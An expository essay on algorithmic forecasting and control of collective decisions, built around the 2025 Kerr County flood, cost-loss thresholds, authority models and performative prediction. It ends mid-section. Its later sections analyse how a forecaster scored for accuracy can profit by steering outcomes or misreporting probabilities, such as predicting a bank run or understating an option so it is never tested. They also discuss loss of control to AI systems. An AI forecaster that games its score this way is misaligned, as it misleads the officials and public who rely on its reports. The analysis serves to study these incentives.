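# Algorithmic forecasting in place of human judgment, and who controls collective choices

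## What a forecast contributes to a decision, and who controls each step

Algorithmic forecasting is the use of a rule or model to make a prediction that a person would otherwise have made by judgment. Judges see scores for the chance that a defendant will miss a court date, lenders see scores for the chance that a borrower will default, and weather agencies run models of the atmosphere. Since about 2024, language models (the kind of system behind chatbots) have also been used to forecast, and they can give a probability for almost any question that can be put into words. Many of the choices that rest on these forecasts are collective, meaning that a court, agency, government or firm makes them for a whole group. It is hard to say in general whether an institution that hands over the forecast also hands over the choice, because the forecast is only one step in the decision and different people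 control different steps.

### From the river to the inquiry

One example is an official deciding whether to evacuate a river town before heavy rain arrives. Kerr County, Texas, faced a similar situation in the early hours of July 4, 2025, when a flash flood on the Guadalupe River killed 117 people there. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Review of the National Weather Service's Actions to Support Kerr County* (2026) describes who did what.

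Before anyone can forecast a flood, someone has to define the target, which is the outcome the system is meant to predict. At Hunt, a community on the river, federal weather authorities count 10 feet of water as minor flooding, 12 feet as moderate and 22 feet as major, according to CBS News' *One year after Texas' deadliest flood in decades, survivors rebuild* (2026). In the flood it describes, the river passed 10 feet at about 3:00 a.m. and 22 feet at 4:10. The choice of mark changes how much notice residents are recorded as having had. The National Weather Service warned Hunt at 1:14 a.m., which was 106 minutes before flood stage, according to Scripps News' *NWS gave uneven warnings, faced communication gaps in deadly Texas flood* (2026), and 176 minutes before the river reached 22 feet. Residents care about a different outcome, whether the water will reach their houses. Officials told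 people on one road near Crystal City to leave for that reason in July 2026, as Texas Public Radio's *Texas floods 2026* (2026) reported.

Federal staff control the next two steps, the data and the model. The US Geological Survey supplies the river gauge readings. A river forecast center in Fort Worth, which covers some 400,000 square miles, produces the river forecasts but issues no public alerts. It passes its guidance to a local forecast office near San Antonio, whose meteorologists combine it with radar, rainfall and weather models and decide whether to warn any of their 33 counties. These three federal offices can produce the forecast without any involvement from the county's own officials.

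The local office had also chosen the threshold at which a forecast leads to action. The lowest grade of flash flood warning does not go to mobile phones. Because its area floods so readily, the office chose to label every flash flood warning with one of the two higher damage tags, so that all of them would reach phones. This increased the number of phone alerts without changing the forecasts, but people who get many alerts may start to ignore them. The Texas Tribune's *Key differences spared Texas lives in second straight July flood* reports that some people who received alerts in 2025 did not worry because floods are so common there.

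After a warning, an official must still decide whether to order an evacuation. In Texas, the county judge (who heads the county's government) or a mayor may order one. In Rhode Island, according to the State of Rhode Island's *How Evacuation Decisions Are Made*, local officials decide with the help of computer models, after conference calls with the state and the Weather Service. A sample plan in the US Federal Emergency Management Agency's *Evacuation Operations* lets the incident commander on the scene decide when danger is immediate, but leaves the decision to the authority that declares the emergency when the threat builds slowly. Officials sometimes disagree about who has the power to order an evacuation. The Herald's *In light of Silvana flood confusion, who can order evacuations?* (2024) reports that any incident commander can trigger an evacuation in one Washington State county, while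 a spokesperson for a neighbouring county said only the county executive could. A local fire chief thought the neighbouring county was wrong about the law.

In Kerr County, the obstacle was reaching officials, not the law. The Texas Tribune reported that the county judge and the emergency coordinator were asleep when the flood struck. Forecasters called the coordinator and the sheriff's office between 3:38 and 4:42 a.m. but could not get through.

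Review is the last step, and its findings can change all the others. Kerrville, 9.5 miles downstream of Hunt, got 26 minutes' notice against a goal of 65, and the inspector general objected to averaging such figures over a region because the average would hide local differences. In 1997 the Weather Service predicted for weeks that the Red River would peak at 49 feet at Grand Forks, North Dakota, but it reached 54. According to MPR News' *Flood forecasting improves after 1997 disaster* (2007), the agency then made big changes to its flood forecasting. A later study of that flood, *Caveant admonitus ("Let the forewarned beware")*, looked for breakdowns in data collection, forecasting, dissemination, decision-making and action, and in the links between them. The unanswered phone calls of 2025 were a breakdown in one of those links.

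It is harder to tell which repair works. Kerr County had a new warning system when the Guadalupe flooded again in July 2026, and only one person died there. This is weak evidence for the system, because the flood spread over several days and came largely in daylight.

### The threshold rule

How much of the decision does the forecast settle? Suppose that evacuating the town costs an amount C whether or not the river floods, and that it avoids a loss L if the river does flood. Let p be the probability of a flood. Staying put then costs pL on average and leaving costs C, so leaving is the cheaper course when pL is greater than C, or

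p > C/L.

Meteorologists call this the cost-loss model, and *GenCast* (2023), a paper on a machine-learned weather model, traces it to work by Thompson in 1952 and Murphy in 1977. If the cost of evacuating, C, is 1 million dollars and the loss from a flood without evacuation, L, is 10 million, the threshold is 10%. At a forecast of 8%, waiting carries an expected loss of 800,000 dollars, so the official should wait. At 12%, the expected loss is 1.2 million, so she should evacuate. Her estimates of C and L and her legal powers are the same in both cases, but whoever changed the forecast from 8% to 12% has reversed her decision.

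*MW-Nowcast* (2026), on a system that forecasts extreme rain up to six hours ahead, calculates probability in a common way, by running the forecast many times with small differences and counting the share of runs in which rainfall reaches a chosen rate. With 50 runs, the probability is 8% if 4 runs reach that rate and 12% if 6 do. That small difference can decide whether people are evacuated. The probability also depends on the chosen rainfall rate. Lowering that rate can only add runs to the count, so the probability can rise without any change in the weather.

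The rule gives the official more discretion than this suggests, but only if she can use it. L includes a monetary value for human lives, which no forecast supplies. It also counts only the loss that evacuating would prevent. If notice is so short that leaving would save only 6 million of the 10 million, the threshold rises to about 17% and a forecast of 12% no longer justifies evacuation. The official's decision also depends on how far she trusts the forecast. *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) describes a user as taking a forecast "at face value" when she compares it with her cost-loss ratio and knows nothing more about its reliability. An official who knows that past forecasts of 12% came true only 6% of the time would wait, but she cannot make that correction if she has never seen the track record.

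Forecasters do not need to know the threshold at which each user will act. *GenCast* shows its results for a range of cost-loss ratios, since some users will act on a small chance of disaster and others only when they are nearly sure. *MW-Nowcast* does the same on a scale where 1 is a perfect forecast and 0 is the best a user could do from the long-run climate record alone. For each ratio, it reports the value at the best available probability threshold, so a town that picks its threshold badly will get less value from the same system.

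Warning services often replace the single threshold with a table that combines severity and likelihood, and the wording of its categories can determine whether a warning is issued. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (Taggart and Wilke, 2025) compares two forecasts under a scheme that requires at least a 10% chance in some category for a warning. The first gives a 9% chance each of moderate, severe and extreme rain, 27% in total, and produces no warning. The second gives an 11% chance of moderate rain and no chance of anything worse, yet produces a yellow warning. Taggart and Wilke propose defining the categories as "moderate or worse", "severe or worse" and so on. They also point out that where categories are vague, two forecasters with identical probabilities can issue different warnings, and they want agencies to settle the criteria with the people who depend on the service. That seems right,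 because drafting the categories takes meteorological knowledge but also gives the drafters some control over when warnings are issued.

### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure of accuracy for probability forecasts is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), averaged over many questions. Lower scores are better. A flood forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the flood comes and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Answering 0.5 to every question scores 0.25.

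Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to report the probability they believe. If the true chance is 0.8, a forecast of 0.8 scores 0.16 on average (0.8 × 0.04 plus 0.2 × 0.64), while an exaggerated forecast of 1.0 scores 0.20, which is worse. But the score doesn't measure how the forecast is used. On a night without a flood, a forecast of 8% scores 0.0064 and one of 12% scores 0.0144, but only the second crosses the 10% threshold for evacuating the town. Two systems can therefore have nearly equal accuracy scores and still lead to opposite decisions when their forecasts are near the threshold.

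### Kinds of system and ways of using them

The simplest source for the 8% or the 12% is a fixed statistical rule, such as a table that gives points for wet soil and for each inch of rain upstream, then turns the total into a probability. Anyone can check it by hand, and a committee can change it by editing a line. A model trained for one task, as in *GenCast*, gets its internal numbers from past cases. People choose the target and the training data but don't write those numbers, and an odd result is harder to trace to a cause. A language-model forecaster takes a question in ordinary words, looks up material and returns a probability. Whoever words the question sets the target ("Will the river flood?" and "Will water enter homes on Main Street by 6 a.m.?" are different questions). The system also chooses much of its own evidence, a job people do when they build a points table.

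How an institution uses the forecast matters at least as much. It can treat the forecast as advice, so that nothing happens until an official acts. It can make the forecast a default with override, so that the sirens sound at 10% unless the duty officer stops them. Or it can let the forecast trigger the action with no official involved. An official can decide either way under both advice and a default, but the two differ when the official does nothing. If the official is asleep, for example, the town evacuates under the default but not under advice.

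Real decision chains combine these arrangements. The San Antonio office receives the river center's forecast as advice. Once a meteorologist there issues a warning with the right tag, it goes automatically to phones in the area. FEMA runs the alerting network but does not review or approve the message.

### Authority and the four powers of control

The sleeping official held every legal right she needed. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over what gets decided, whoever holds that right. A superior can always reverse a subordinate, but she will rubber-stamp the decisions of one who knows much more than she does and wants roughly the same things. Overload and urgency also push her to rubber-stamp, because they leave her no time to inform herself.

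The analogy with a forecasting system needs some care, because Aghion and Tirole have in mind a subordinate with interests of his own, such as a career, and a river model has no interests. If an official approves whatever the model produces, some of the real authority may belong to the people who chose its target, trained it or set the threshold, and they may work in another city and never hear of the case.

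Control over a chain like this one consists of four powers.

1. Setting the target and the threshold. The official flood stages at Hunt are an exercise of this power, and so is the San Antonio office's policy on phone alerts.
2. Noticing errors. This takes information from outside the system. Forecasters wanted reports from the ground in Kerr County that night and could not get them.
3. Overriding in a single case. An override is a decision by the responsible person that departs from what the system recommended, such as evacuating at 8% because the creek behind the school is already over the road.
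4. Changing or withdrawing the system. Residents of the Red River valley could criticise the Weather Service in 1997, but it was the Weather Service that changed the forecasting.

People can hold one of these without the others. An official who may override a forecast but cannot tell a good one from a bad one has a formal right but little practical control. Counting overrides will not reveal this problem, because an official who never overrides the system may rely on it completely or may have checked every case and agreed.

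### Machines and other people

Discussions of losing control to algorithms tend to confuse whether control passes from people to machines with whether it passes from some people to others. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and they insist that it is always relative to who has it and at what level.

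Suppose the county buys a trained flood model with a factory setting that orders evacuation at a 10% chance of flooding. The judge has lost some control to the company's engineers, who picked the target and the setting, but the machine has not set any goals. If the county's commissioners chose the 10% themselves and can end the contract, control has moved from the judge to the commissioners. It would make sense to say that people had lost control to the machine if the system revised its own target and threshold after every storm, in ways that neither the company nor the county could follow or stop.

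Chin and colleagues argue that people can lose control through disruption alone, without an AI system gaining it. Something similar happened without AI on the night of the Kerr County flood. Nobody was in a position to decide for the county during the critical hours, because the officials with the authority to order an evacuation were asleep and the forecasters who were awake could only issue warnings.

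## Formal models of a decision-maker who relies on a better forecaster

A diligent, competent official who holds every legal power and is not overawed by a machine can still lose influence over a decision if the machine forecasts better than she does. Simple models from statistics and economics show that this can happen just because she wants the best estimate she can get.

### How much weight her own estimate deserves

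Suppose the official in the river town has to estimate how high the river will crest. She makes her own estimate, h, and a flood model supplies another, m. Neither runs high or low on average, but each misses by a typical amount (its standard deviation), σ_h for her and σ_m for the machine. She blends the two by putting a weight w on her own estimate and the rest on the machine's:

combined estimate = wh + (1 − w)m.

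If her mistakes have nothing to do with the machine's, the variance (average squared error) of the blend is

w²σ_h² + (1 − w)²σ_m².

Raising w brings in more of her error and less of the machine's. The total is smallest where these two effects balance, at wσ_h² = (1 − w)σ_m², which gives

w = σ_m² / (σ_m² + σ_h²).

The weight on her own forecast is therefore the machine's variance divided by the sum of the two variances. The results below assume that her own error is 10 inches.

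| Machine's error (inches) | Weight on her estimate | Error of the blend (inches) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 7.07 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 4.47 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 1.96 |

The weight on her estimate falls quickly because the formula squares the errors. She knows as much about the river in the bottom row as in the top one, but her estimate gets only about a twenty-fifth of the weight there. If the town ignored her, its error would rise imperceptibly, from 1.96 inches to 2.

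### When both make the same mistakes

The assumption of independent errors flatters her, since she and the model probably read the same river gauges. *Combining Forecasts*, a review of empirical studies, reports that forecasts are almost always positively correlated, and often highly so. Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023), in *Too similar to combine?*, give the version of the formula that allows for a correlation ρ between the errors, which they credit to Bates and Granger in 1969:

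w = (σ_m² − ρσ_hσ_m) / (σ_h² + σ_m² − 2ρσ_hσ_m).

If her error is 10, the model's is 5, and the two errors have a correlation of 0.5, the numerator is 25 − 25, so her weight is zero. This would happen, for example, if she started from the same information as the model and then added mistakes of her own, so that leaving her out would discard only those mistakes.

Above that correlation her weight turns negative. At 0.7 it is −0.18, so if her estimate is 10 inches higher than the machine's, the best blend is nearly 2 inches *lower* than the machine's. This happens because, when two forecasters tend to miss in the same direction and one misses by more, the gap between their estimates indicates which way both have missed. But Radchenko and colleagues also find that the weights in this region are very unstable, and forecasters usually set negative weights to zero.

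She earns a weight through knowledge that the machine lacks, and this knowledge can vary from night to night. If she can see that the creek behind the school has flooded the road, and the model has no sensor there, her error that night might be 2 inches against the machine's 5. If their errors are independent, her weight would then be 0.86. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes a statistical test for such knowledge, which checks whether people's predictions still help predict the outcome among cases that the model cannot distinguish.

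### What a shift in the machine's output can do

If the official gives her personal estimate a weight of 0.2 and the machine's output a weight of 0.8, someone who adds 10 inches to the output without her knowledge raises her combined estimate by 8 inches. To raise it that much by persuasion, they would have to raise her personal estimate by 40 inches.

That shift is enough to reverse a decision. Suppose both estimates put the crest 6 inches below the lowest doorsteps in town. If errors follow a bell curve and the blend has an error of 4.47 inches, the chance of water in the houses is 9%, just under the 10% threshold for evacuation used earlier. After the shift, the blend puts the crest 2 inches above the doorsteps, and she calculates a 67% chance.

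She would probably not notice an extra 10 inches on the night, because her estimate and the machine's normally differ by about 11. The river gauge gives a better check afterwards, because a machine with a typical error of 5 inches would miss by 10 or more in only about one flood in twenty. But someone has to record the forecasts and gauge readings, and the check is harder when acting on a forecast changes the outcome.

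The influence she has lost goes to whoever can change the output, such as the vendor's engineers or a manager with access to the settings. The change need not be deliberate, since a faulty software update that added 10 inches would have the same effect.

### The incentive to stay informed

The weighting formula treats the official's knowledge as fixed, but knowledge takes effort. Aghion and Tirole build that effort into their model of formal and real authority. A superior and a subordinate choose among projects whose payoffs neither knows at first. By investigating, the superior learns the payoffs with probability E and the subordinate with probability e. Her favourite project is worth B to her and his is worth αB on average, where α measures how closely their interests agree. She chooses for herself when she is informed and otherwise approves whatever he proposes, so her expected return,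 before the cost of her effort, is

EB + (1 − E)eαB.

The subordinate has real authority in a share (1 − E)e of cases. The superior's gain from raising E slightly is proportional to (1 − αe)B. If α is 0.8, that is 0.6B when the subordinate is informed half the time and 0.28B when he is informed nine times in ten. She therefore has less reason to investigate when he is better informed, and so approves his proposals unexamined more often.

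If a forecasting system takes the subordinate's place, α measures how well its target matches what the official cares about. A more accurate system with a better target gives her less reason to keep up her own knowledge of the river. Aghion and Tirole also find that a superior can gain by taking on more subordinates than she can properly supervise, because people show more initiative when they don't expect to be overruled. This result doesn't carry over to a flood model, which has no initiative to encourage, although the company developing it might work harder if left alone.

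The theory also covers arrangements in which the subordinate acts without prior approval and stopping him is a burden for the superior. She then intervenes only when the stakes outweigh that burden. If sirens sound by default, making them harder to stop therefore moves real authority away from the duty officer, even if her right to stop them is unchanged.

An uninformed superior still has some leverage. If one of the possible projects would harm her, she can refuse to approve anything until the subordinate supplies verifiable evidence that rules that project out. An official could demand such evidence from the supplier of a forecast. Her position is weaker if the system also draws up the options. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies the theory to AI and argues that a system which proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even if managers still give final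 approval. An official who sees only "evacuate the town" and "wait" may never consider evacuating just the school.

### Why an organisation might prefer a worse machine

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts this model to an organisation that must give the final say to either its employee or its machine. The machine identifies the organisation's best option with probability E, at no extra cost. The employee finds her own preferred option with probability e, which depends on her effort. If the machine has the final say, her findings matter only when the machine finds nothing. If she has the final say, she uses her own findings when she has any and otherwise uses the machine's. In both cases, a better machine reduces her effort, which Athey and colleagues describe as the temptation to "fall asleep at the wheel". Her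 effort is also lower when the machine has the final say than when she does.

The table shows one case with their payoffs and one of their cost functions, where the cost of effort rises with the square of effort. The organisation gets 100 from its best outcome and 80 from the employee's favourite option. The employee gets half as much from the organisation's favourite as from her own.

| Chance the machine finds the best option | Her effort if the machine decides | Organisation's return | Her effort if she decides | Organisation's return |
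|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no machine) | – | – | 1.00 | 80 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 70 | 0.75 | 72.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 80 | 0.63 | 78 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 91 | 0.55 | 84.5 |

A machine that works half the time leaves this organisation worse off than having no machine, whoever decides, because the organisation loses more from the employee's reduced effort than it gains from the machine. Once the machine works nine times in ten, the organisation does best by letting it decide.

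In between, the organisation may want to keep the AI below its technical best so that the employee stays alert. Athey and colleagues call such a system "unreliable AI" when it has the final say. Where the employee has the final say, they suggest that an "antagonistic AI", biased towards options she dislikes, could also keep her alert. For example, a flood system that erred towards recommending midnight evacuations would give a duty officer who hates them a reason to check the creek. The organisation benefits only if the bias is bad enough for the employee relative to the harm it does the organisation.

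These results describe what could happen, and they depend heavily on how strongly the employee's effort responds to the machine. The case in the table assumes an employee who always finds an answer when she works alone, so her effort can fall a lot. A mediocre machine would do less damage if she were less diligent to begin with.

Using the best machine and paying people to check it gets expensive. Suppose an employee values the effort of checking an answer at one dollar, and checking catches every mistake. To make checking worthwhile, a bonus for correct answers must be at least 10 dollars if the machine is right 90% of the time, and 1,000 dollars if it is right 99.9% of the time. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves more generally that, when pay depends only on accuracy, the payment needed to sustain any human effort grows without limit as the machine improves.

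People can also defer to a machine that is *less* accurate than they are because thinking takes effort. In the model of *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), a person accepts the machine's answer unless her advantage in accuracy exceeds the effort of thinking divided by the total at stake (the reward for being right plus the penalty for being wrong). If the effort is equivalent to a loss of 1 and the stakes total 10, someone who would be right 85% of the time accepts the answer of a machine that is right 80% of the time. The proposed remedy is a bonus for deciding independently, which rewards the effort directly.

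### Where the assumptions fail

The weighting formula assumes that the official knows both error rates, but she has to estimate them from past cases. *The forecast combination puzzle* (Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues) shows that errors in the estimated weights make the combined forecast less accurate, often so much that a plain average does better. A plain average gives her forecast a weight of one half, but when her error is 10 and the machine's is 5, the average has an error of 5.6, which is worse than the machine alone. In the same example, if her estimate of the ideal weight is typically off by more than 0.2, she would do better to use the machine's forecast alone. Uncertainty about the weights strengthens the case for including her forecast mainly when the machine is new and nobody knows which of them is more accurate.

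Another assumption is that everyone agrees on the target and on how much each kind of mistake matters. The formula treats a crest 10 inches above the forecast as no worse than one 10 inches below it, but for a town facing a flood, the higher crest is usually worse. According to work reviewed in *Forecast combinations* (2022), the best weights change a great deal when errors in one direction matter more than errors in the other, so choosing the weights is partly a decision about goals. Even a small mismatch in the target can matter. In *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes*, Kim, Byun and colleagues (2026) adjusted official forecasts of electricity demand in seven European zones, weighting each correction by its past performance. Judged by the final demand figures, the system improved the forecasts in all seven zones when it learned from those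 figures, but in only four when it learned from provisional ones.

The formula also assumes that the machine is unbiased, which is false if it has a hidden shift. An official who suspects a shift of 10 inches but doesn't know its direction should add 100 to the machine's variance of 25, which raises her own weight from 0.2 to 0.56. If her suspicion is wrong, her blend has an error of 6 inches, compared with 5 if she had copied the machine. Her distrust then preserves her influence but makes her forecast less accurate, and an official whose superiors judge her on accuracy may not be able to accept that.

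### Deferring on facts while keeping the goals

There is a good case that deferring to a better forecaster does not reduce an official's control, because the machine estimates a fact and the official still decides what to do about it. Towns with different evacuation thresholds can all defer completely on the forecast and still choose differently. A better forecast even gives them more control in Chin and colleagues' sense, because it helps each town achieve its own goals.

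This argument works if the system reports the probability of the outcome the official cares about, rather than a recommendation with someone else's threshold built in. She must also be free to act on her own threshold, and someone on her side must be able to notice if the system's output shifts. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) cites a result that, under standard conditions, adopting an expert's probabilities is equivalent to deferring to the expert's decisions. This equivalence makes sense if the expert applies her goals, but she may not know whether the system does, and the paper's framework treats both the system's goals and its competence as uncertain.

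*Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) proposes that people treat a machine's advice as part of their total evidence instead of a replacement for it, partly to keep them engaged and give them a reason to oversee the machine. The weighting formula already does this, and it can still give the official a weight of 0.04. The proposal protects her influence only to the extent that she has evidence the machine lacks.

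Even when an official keeps control of the goals, those goals determine fewer decisions as forecasts improve. Suppose three towns evacuate when the chance of a flood reaches 5%, 20% and 50% respectively. At a forecast of 12%, only the first town evacuates, but all three evacuate at 97% and stay at 2%. A perfect forecaster would give only 0% or 100%, so the thresholds would hardly matter. If the forecasts are right, each town does what it would have chosen with full knowledge. But anyone who could change a forecast from 2% to 97% undetected would be deciding for all three towns, whatever their thresholds.

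## Formal models of forecasts that change what they predict

A forecast of what people will do can change what they do, because they can read it and react. A flood forecast, by contrast, has no effect on how high the river rises. Suppose a newspaper publishes an AI system's estimate of the chance that a local bank will fail this month. If the estimate is low, depositors leave their money in the bank and it has a 5% chance of failing, but if the estimate is high, they rush to withdraw and the chance is 98%. The newspaper could therefore print either 5% or 98% and be accurate.

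The Brier score does not treat these two accurate forecasts equally. When the forecast and the true chance are both p, the expected score is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p),

which is 0.0475 at 5% and 0.0196 at 98%. Lower is better, so a forecaster whose pay depends on accuracy does better by predicting the run, even though the prediction ruins the bank. The score favours whichever outcome is closer to certain. If a low forecast left only a 1% chance of failure, its expected score would be 0.0099, and the same forecaster would do better by keeping the bank open.

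In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call a forecast performative when acting on it changes how likely the predicted outcome is. Their examples are traffic forecasts, credit scores and stock price predictions.

### Published forecasts that come true

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a review also called *Performative Prediction*, trace the problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern. He argued in 1928 that statistics and economic theory could not forecast the economy, because any forecast with enough authority and reach would change the activity it described. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, found a partial answer. It can be shown on a square graph with the published forecast along the bottom and the resulting chance up the side. If the chance responds to the forecast without sudden jumps, its curve runs unbroken from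 the left edge to the right, so it must touch the diagonal. At that point, called a fixed point, the forecast equals the chance it produces.

There can be several such points. In a bank-run example from Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, the chance of a run after a forecast of p is

p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9),

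which has fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%. Suppose a newspaper starts by printing 50%, which produces a chance of 47.6%, and then keeps printing whatever chance its last forecast produced. The figure drifts down to 10%. If the newspaper starts at 70%, the figure drifts up to 90%. Every revision is honest, but the first number determines how likely the run becomes.

If the response to a forecast jumps, there may be no accurate forecast at all. Perdomo and colleagues describe an outcome that is certain to happen when the forecast is below 50% and certain not to happen otherwise. A road would behave like this if every driver took it when the forecast chance of a jam was below 50% and avoided it otherwise. A forecast of 0% would cause a jam, the corrected forecast of 100% would empty the road, and further corrections would keep alternating between the two.

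### Repeated retraining

When a forecast goes wrong, institutions usually retrain the model on newer data. A lending example, adapted from a coin-flip model in Perdomo and colleagues, shows what retraining does when the forecast affects the outcome. A bank sorts applicants into a risky group and a safe group. If it forecasts a 50% chance of default for everyone and charges them all the same interest rate, 70% of the risky group default. Each 10-percentage-point increase in the forecast for the risky group raises their interest rate enough to add 2 percentage points to their true risk of default.

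After the first year, the bank retrains and forecasts that 70% of the risky group will default. It charges them more, and 74% default. It retrains again and forecasts 74%, and 74.8% default. The process settles at 75%, where the forecast matches the defaults it helps cause.

In the general theory, θ stands for a model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from using the model. A model is *performatively stable* if no other model would have a lower expected loss on D(θ), so retraining would leave it unchanged. It is *performatively optimal* if no other model would have a lower expected loss when each is judged on the data it would itself produce. The stable forecast for the risky group is 75%, with an expected squared error of 0.1875. The optimal forecast is about 83%, although only about 77% of the group would then default. Its expected squared error is lower, at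 0.1833, because the exaggerated forecast pushes more people into default and makes the group easier to predict.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ/β.

Here ε measures how strongly the data respond to changes in the model, γ measures how sharply the loss curves upward around the best model, and β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change as the data or the model changes. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. If that ratio is one half, ten rounds reduce the distance to less than a thousandth of its original size. If people react too strongly to small changes in the model, the ratio is no longer below one, and in some cases retraining never settles.

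Convergence is only partly reassuring. Perdomo and colleagues show that stable and optimal models are close when the data are not very sensitive to the model, but Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic point out in *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) that a stable model can be far from optimal. Stability and optimality are also defined only by the loss that the model's designer chose to measure. For the applicants, the 75% default rate is worse than the original 70%.

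The bank would also have trouble noticing the harm. At the stable point, the forecast and the actual default rate are both 75%, so an auditor who checks accuracy would find nothing wrong. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers for this reason. To learn how its forecasts affect defaults, the bank would have to offer some risky applicants the ordinary rate and compare the results. A good forecast can also look inaccurate. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) gives the example of a disease forecast that later seems too pessimistic because it led to drastic public health measures that worked.

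### Performative power

How much a forecaster can influence an outcome depends on its position as well as its model. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, propose a measure of this. For each change that a firm could make to its algorithm, take the average distance that the change would move the people who use its service, in whatever behaviour the investigator cares about. Performative power is the largest of these averages:

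P = sup over f of the average over u of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))],

where z(u) is participant u's current data and z_f(u) is what that data would be if the firm took action f. If the newspaper currently prints 5% and could print 98%, its power over the bank's chance of failure is 93 percentage points.

A firm with this power can reduce its prediction errors either by learning more about how people already behave or by steering them towards behaviour that is easier to predict. A video platform could steer viewers by rewarding channels whose videos are all alike, which would make their audiences more predictable. Hardt and colleagues prove that the gain from steering is at most a constant times the firm's performative power, so a firm with very little of it can do almost no better than learn from existing data.

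In the theoretical model in "Performative Power", a monopoly has the most performative power, and the ability to personalise predictions increases it. Alternatives for users reduce it, and two firms offering perfect substitutes can be enough to bring it to zero. That last result is no reassurance about public institutions, because a defendant cannot take his case to a court with a different risk score in the way a borrower may be able to try another lender.

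Investigators can estimate a lower limit on this power by changing one thing and measuring the effect. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report online experiments in which consistently ranking the top search result lower diverted as much as 66% of its traffic. They imagine a shopping site that gets 80% of its search visitors from Google, 70% of them while it ranks first or second. They reduce the effect by a fifth to allow for time in second place and calculate that Google could influence 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66, or about 30%, of the site's search traffic. Only the 66% comes from the experiments, and the other figures are assumptions. The 30% is also an estimate of how much traffic Google could influence, whether or not it does.

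### Scoring rules for performative forecasts

Replacing the Brier score with another scoring rule might not fix the newspaper's incentives. The Brier score is one of many *strictly proper* scoring rules, which are guaranteed to reward honest reporting only if forecasts don't influence the outcome. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) quotes a 1956 paper in which McCarthy explicitly assumes that neither the forecaster nor the person who asks for the forecast can influence the event.

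Oesterheld and colleagues drop that assumption and show that the guarantee fails for every strictly proper rule. For each rule, they construct a case where only one forecast is accurate but another earns a better expected score. They also prove that, under fairly mild assumptions about how the world responds to forecasts, the best-scoring forecast is almost never accurate unless it lies at an extreme such as 0% or 100%.

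The size of the error is easy to find for the Brier score. If the forecast is p and the true chance is q, the expected score is q(1 − 2p) + p². Suppose q rises by α for each unit increase in p. Setting the slope of the expected score to zero gives

p − q = α(p − ½).

The best-scoring forecast is therefore more extreme than the true probability, and the exaggeration grows with the forecaster's influence. In the lending example, α is 0.2 and the forecast of 83% is 33 points above one half, so it exceeds the true probability of 77% by nearly 7 points. In the bank-run example with three fixed points, honest forecasts of 10% and 90% both have an expected score of 0.09. A forecast of 100% scores better, at 0.054, although the chance of a run is then only 94.6%.

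For questions with two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues find scoring rules that keep the best forecast as close to accurate as desired, if the forecaster's influence has a known limit. These rules reward accuracy exponentially more at some probabilities than at others. An expert might earn millions of dollars for accuracy near 67% and a few cents for it near 50%, and they prove that any rule with the same guarantee has this defect. When several forecasts would be accurate, the rules also make the forecaster prefer either the highest or the lowest. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. In 948 simulated cases with five outcomes, the best forecasts under the quadratic score (equivalent to Brier) missed the true probabilities by an average of 0.10, measured as the straight-line distance between the two sets of five numbers.

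In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) adds audits to a two-outcome model and finds a simple class of scoring rules that removes the incentive to manipulate the outcome. Another option is to train a system to match the outcomes that its last forecast produced, without rewarding it for changing them. Oesterheld and colleagues show that several such procedures lead to accurate forecasts. But when forecasts of a 10% and a 90% chance of a run would both prove accurate, these procedures do not favor either one, and the result can depend on where training began.

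Whether a real forecasting system would learn to steer the outcomes it predicts depends on how its developers select it. A model fitted once to historical records is not rewarded for changing the future. If developers test several versions on live users and keep the one that scores best, they may unintentionally select one that steers outcomes.

### When only the chosen option gets a score

An adviser can gain from steering a decision even when only the decision-maker sees the forecast. Suppose an agency must choose between programme A, which would succeed half the time, and programme B, which would succeed 5% of the time. It asks an adviser to forecast each programme's chance of success and adopts the one with the higher forecast. It applies the Brier score, where lower is better, to that forecast alone, because it will never see how the other programme would have done. An honest adviser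 gets A chosen and has an expected score of 0.25. If she instead says A has no chance and gives an honest 5% for B, the agency chooses B and never tests her false claim about A, and her expected score is 0.0475.

Markets have the same weakness, because they pay traders for improving on the current price. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a manager hiring one of two developers. The market gives developer A a 60% chance of finishing on time and developer B an 80% chance. A trader who believes the right figures are 70% and 80% can earn money only by correcting the forecast for A, and that correction pays only if the manager hires A. She therefore gains by making B, the better candidate, look worse so that the manager hires A.

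Their remedy is to give every option some chance of being selected and to divide the score by that chance. Suppose the agency picks the option with the higher forecast 90% of the time and the other option 10%. The table gives the adviser's expected penalty.

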